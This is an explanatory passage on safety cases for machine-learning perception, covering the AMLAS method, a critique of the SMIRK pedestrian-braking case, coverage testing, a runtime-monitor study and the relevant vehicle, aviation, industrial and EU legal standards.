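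In the fifth stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the network on the hidden data, with at least one check for every requirement. They can also use formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. Hawkins and colleagues caution that such a proof may mean little in practice. For example, a proof that the network's answer for one picture stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little help in predicting how it will perform in rain. The argument also needs evidence that the test platform represents the device in service, but the guidance does not develop this point.

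In the sixth stage, engineers install the network in the system and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. They also record the errors they expect and arrange to check that their assumptions still hold during use. For example, if a car's pedestrian detector was developed for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it becomes too dark.

A problem at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. AMLAS has two limits that matter for hazard alarms. It takes the acceptable level of risk from the engineers of the wider system and assumes they set it correctly. It also focuses on networks that learn from labelled data before deployment, so it gives little help with a camera that adapts its network in the field.

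### SMIRK, a complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and published the requirements, code, data and results. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is a rural road with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, a speed limit of 70 km/h and clear daytime weather. The safety case still needed 34 documents and other items of evidence.

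When the car's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a novelty detector examines that part of the image. It compresses the pixels into 1,024 numbers, reconstructs the pixels from those numbers and measures the error, which should be larger for an unfamiliar object. If the error is too large, SMIRK does not brake.

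A rejection therefore leaves it to the driver to avoid the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose this response because a driver can brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but can't prevent a sudden, needless stop. The same choice would be dangerous in a smoke camera, because nobody else may be watching the slope.

The researchers trained the detector on three simulated adults and kept three other figures for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran the verification on 208,884 images. The table compares the main requirements with the results, in per cent. The first two rows are shares of all images at that distance, including a few without a pedestrian.

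| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | at most 1 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

SMIRK fails the limit on false detections without the novelty detector, and fails the limit on repeated misses when the detector is added. Borg and colleagues still report that it meets every requirement, because their test tables allow repeated misses in 3% of runs. Their written requirement allows them in only 1%.

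The novelty detector removed 307 false detections within 80 m, some of which were children whose boxes merely fitted badly, but it added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m. Images of the construction worker made up 92% of the added misses, while misses of the woman rose by only 13. This is probably because he looked less like the three adults in the training set than the woman did. A real system with this weakness would protect road workers less than other people.

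The share of missed images also understates the danger. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so one rejected frame can prevent the car from braking at all.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and never braked for a cone or other simple shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice, when the encounter began only 15 or 20 m away. The scenarios were not a random sample of real encounters. Even if they had been, 25 successes in braking would not rule out a failure rate of 11%, by the rule in the previous section.

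Borg and colleagues admit several gaps. Their simulated roads contain almost nothing that a detector could mistake for a person. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the simple shapes share another. The novelty detector was so unreliable for objects less than 10 m away that they switched it off at that range. They state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The most important gap for fog and darkness came from a design change. An early version of the novelty detector examined the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out the simple shapes because they changed too little of the picture. The researchers therefore limited the check to the detected object. Nothing else in the final design measures light or visibility, so the safety case depends on clear daytime weather, but the system cannot detect when those conditions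 end. If fog hides a pedestrian and the object detector draws no box, the novelty detector does not run.

### Showing that the tests covered the conditions

A safety argument that covers an operational design domain (ODD) needs evidence from all of it, including combinations of conditions. Engineers can track this evidence using situation coverage. They list the factors that can vary, give each a few states, make a grid of the possible combinations, and report which cells they have tested.

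Shahbeigi and colleagues propose using such a grid to write requirements as well as for testing. A requirement to identify pedestrians 50 m from a crossing would name the grid rows in which it must hold, for example "no camera fault" or "slight lens scratch". This prevents a developer from meeting a general requirement with results from clean lenses alone. Their position paper has no test results, and its list of factors includes low light but not fog.

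Its 252 combinations also cover each group of camera faults separately. Lens scratches and low light are in different groups, so no combination includes both, although a scratch that is harmless by day may spread headlight glare at night. Crossing all five groups would produce about 81 million combinations.

Pairwise testing, a common compromise, requires every pair of states to occur in at least one test, but not every larger combination. Borg and colleagues used it to reduce 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios to 25, and they state that these cover all pairs. But 25 scenarios cannot cover all pairs, because six types of pedestrian and five walking directions already make 30, and each scenario covers only one of those. Only one of the 25 scenarios has a pedestrian coming straight toward the car, and it ended in a collision at almost full speed.

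### A runtime monitor as part of the argument

Engineers can exclude conditions from the operational design domain (ODD) if tests show that a detector is unreliable in them. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used a runtime monitor to find such conditions. They ran YOLOv5x6, an object detector much larger than a compact classifier, on street photographs labelled with the weather, scene and time of day. They also added measurements such as brightness and contrast.

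The monitor sorted these conditions into ten groups, each with a typical picture that a person can inspect, and learned whether the detector was reliable in each. It is called "fuzzy" because a picture can belong partly to a group. The monitor rated the detector unreliable in two groups, dark city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the ODD and used the results from the other eight in an assurance case, another name for a safety case.

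Their case concerns a stopped car ahead. It multiplies three numbers:

$$0.23 \times 0.0022 \times 1 = 0.00051$$

The estimate of crash risk per frame combines the detector's rate of missed detections with the chance that a new stopped car appears in any one frame, and it assumes that every miss leads to a crash. At ten frames a second, this small per-frame risk amounts to about 18 crashes an hour.

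The last assumption is deliberately pessimistic. In the described system, a crash requires 14 missed frames in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 770 million for each stopped car. The actual chance depends on how often one missed frame follows another, and the safety case has no evidence on this. It also leaves the user to decide the acceptable crash rate, so it has no limit to compare the result with.

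The monitor added little protection when Salvi and colleagues tested it on new pictures from the permitted conditions. The detector made errors on about 40% of the pictures, and the monitor caught about 4% of those errors and none of the hazardous ones. A monitor that rejected pictures at random caught about half of the errors, though it also rejected far more correct answers. Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but it had the lowest safety gain in both comparisons. Its advantage was that it rejected few correct answers.

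Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the limited room for improvement inside a well-chosen operational design domain (ODD). That explanation is hard to accept for a detector that makes errors on 40% of pictures. The safety case also relies on a second monitor to stop the system when it leaves the ODD, but they assumed this monitor and did not build it.

### Tidy arguments and weak evidence

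A diagram that links every claim to evidence looks complete even if the evidence is poor. In the SMIRK case, the box for the limit on repeated misses links to a test report, but readers learn that the limit changed from 1% to 3% only if they open the report. The case also claims that 25 scenarios cover all pairs, but counting shows that they do not. A reviewer who checks only that each document exists would miss both problems.

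Still, the structure of a safety case makes such faults easier to find, because it links each requirement to a particular test and an outsider can compare the two. An outsider can't do this when a manufacturer says only that a product has "passed extensive testing". Borg and colleagues published their case partly so that others could scrutinise it, and readers can find the faults described above using its tables.

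This reply is convincing for published cases with numerical limits, but weaker when the evidence stays inside a company or the reviewers depend on the product's success. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the published record mostly does not show who contributed what. They also cite an earlier paper by Willers and colleagues, who consider it an open question how to decide that a safety case has covered a concern sufficiently.

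A reviewer can learn more from a safety case by starting with its weakest step and asking what result would have disproved the claim. For the smoke camera, the reviewer would look for days when fog covered the slope but the sensor reported good visibility.

### Standards for vehicles, aircraft and industry

The car industry divides the problem between several standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as built. Engineers who follow it first test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely they are. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

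ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, from their requirements and data to their monitoring in service. One criticism is that it assumes target error rates already exist. AMLAS depends on such targets too, and the stopped-car case shows the result of not setting them. Someone has to decide whether missing 5% of fires is acceptable, because testing cannot settle that.

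In aviation, EASA began with "Level 1" systems, which assist a person. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper on these systems as the agency's first usable guidance. The concept paper's second edition, in 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI systems work as a team. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step toward formal rules.

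The main reference for industrial equipment is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function and by how well existing safety methods apply to the technology. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a person detector against it.

ISO/TS 7240-29 is an international specification for video fire detectors, written for alarm systems in and around buildings. Approval under such a specification is evidence only for the fires, distances and lighting used in its tests. A buyer considering an approved detector for a hillside should ask for the test report and look for results in darkness and fog at the distances involved. Without those results, the approval cannot support the first sub-claim in the smoke-camera case.

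### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans, among other means, to achieve this.

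The article sets no maximum miss rate and does not mention fog or darkness. It also doesn't specify a metric, so a provider might declare a high accuracy even if its classifier misses many hazards. A safety case that gives a miss rate for each condition would be much stronger evidence that the level of accuracy is "appropriate".

The EU has deferred these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act leaves such requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws of each sector.

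Whether a smoke camera counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that dispatch firefighters or prioritise emergency calls, and safety components of critical infrastructure. Its recitals give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example of such a component. A forest camera that only alerts a ranger may fall outside the list, even if many people rely on it.

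The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, matters more for a classifier that stops a robot or forklift when it sees a person. It requires an independent body to help assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must set limits that the safety function cannot exceed, even while the machine is learning. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data available for a year.

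Most compact classifiers stop learning before they are sold, and it is disputable whether such a network is "self-evolving". A manufacturer that decides it is not could avoid the mandatory outside assessment, even though a network can miss a person in the dark whether or not it keeps learning. The manufacturer would still have to show that the machine is safe.
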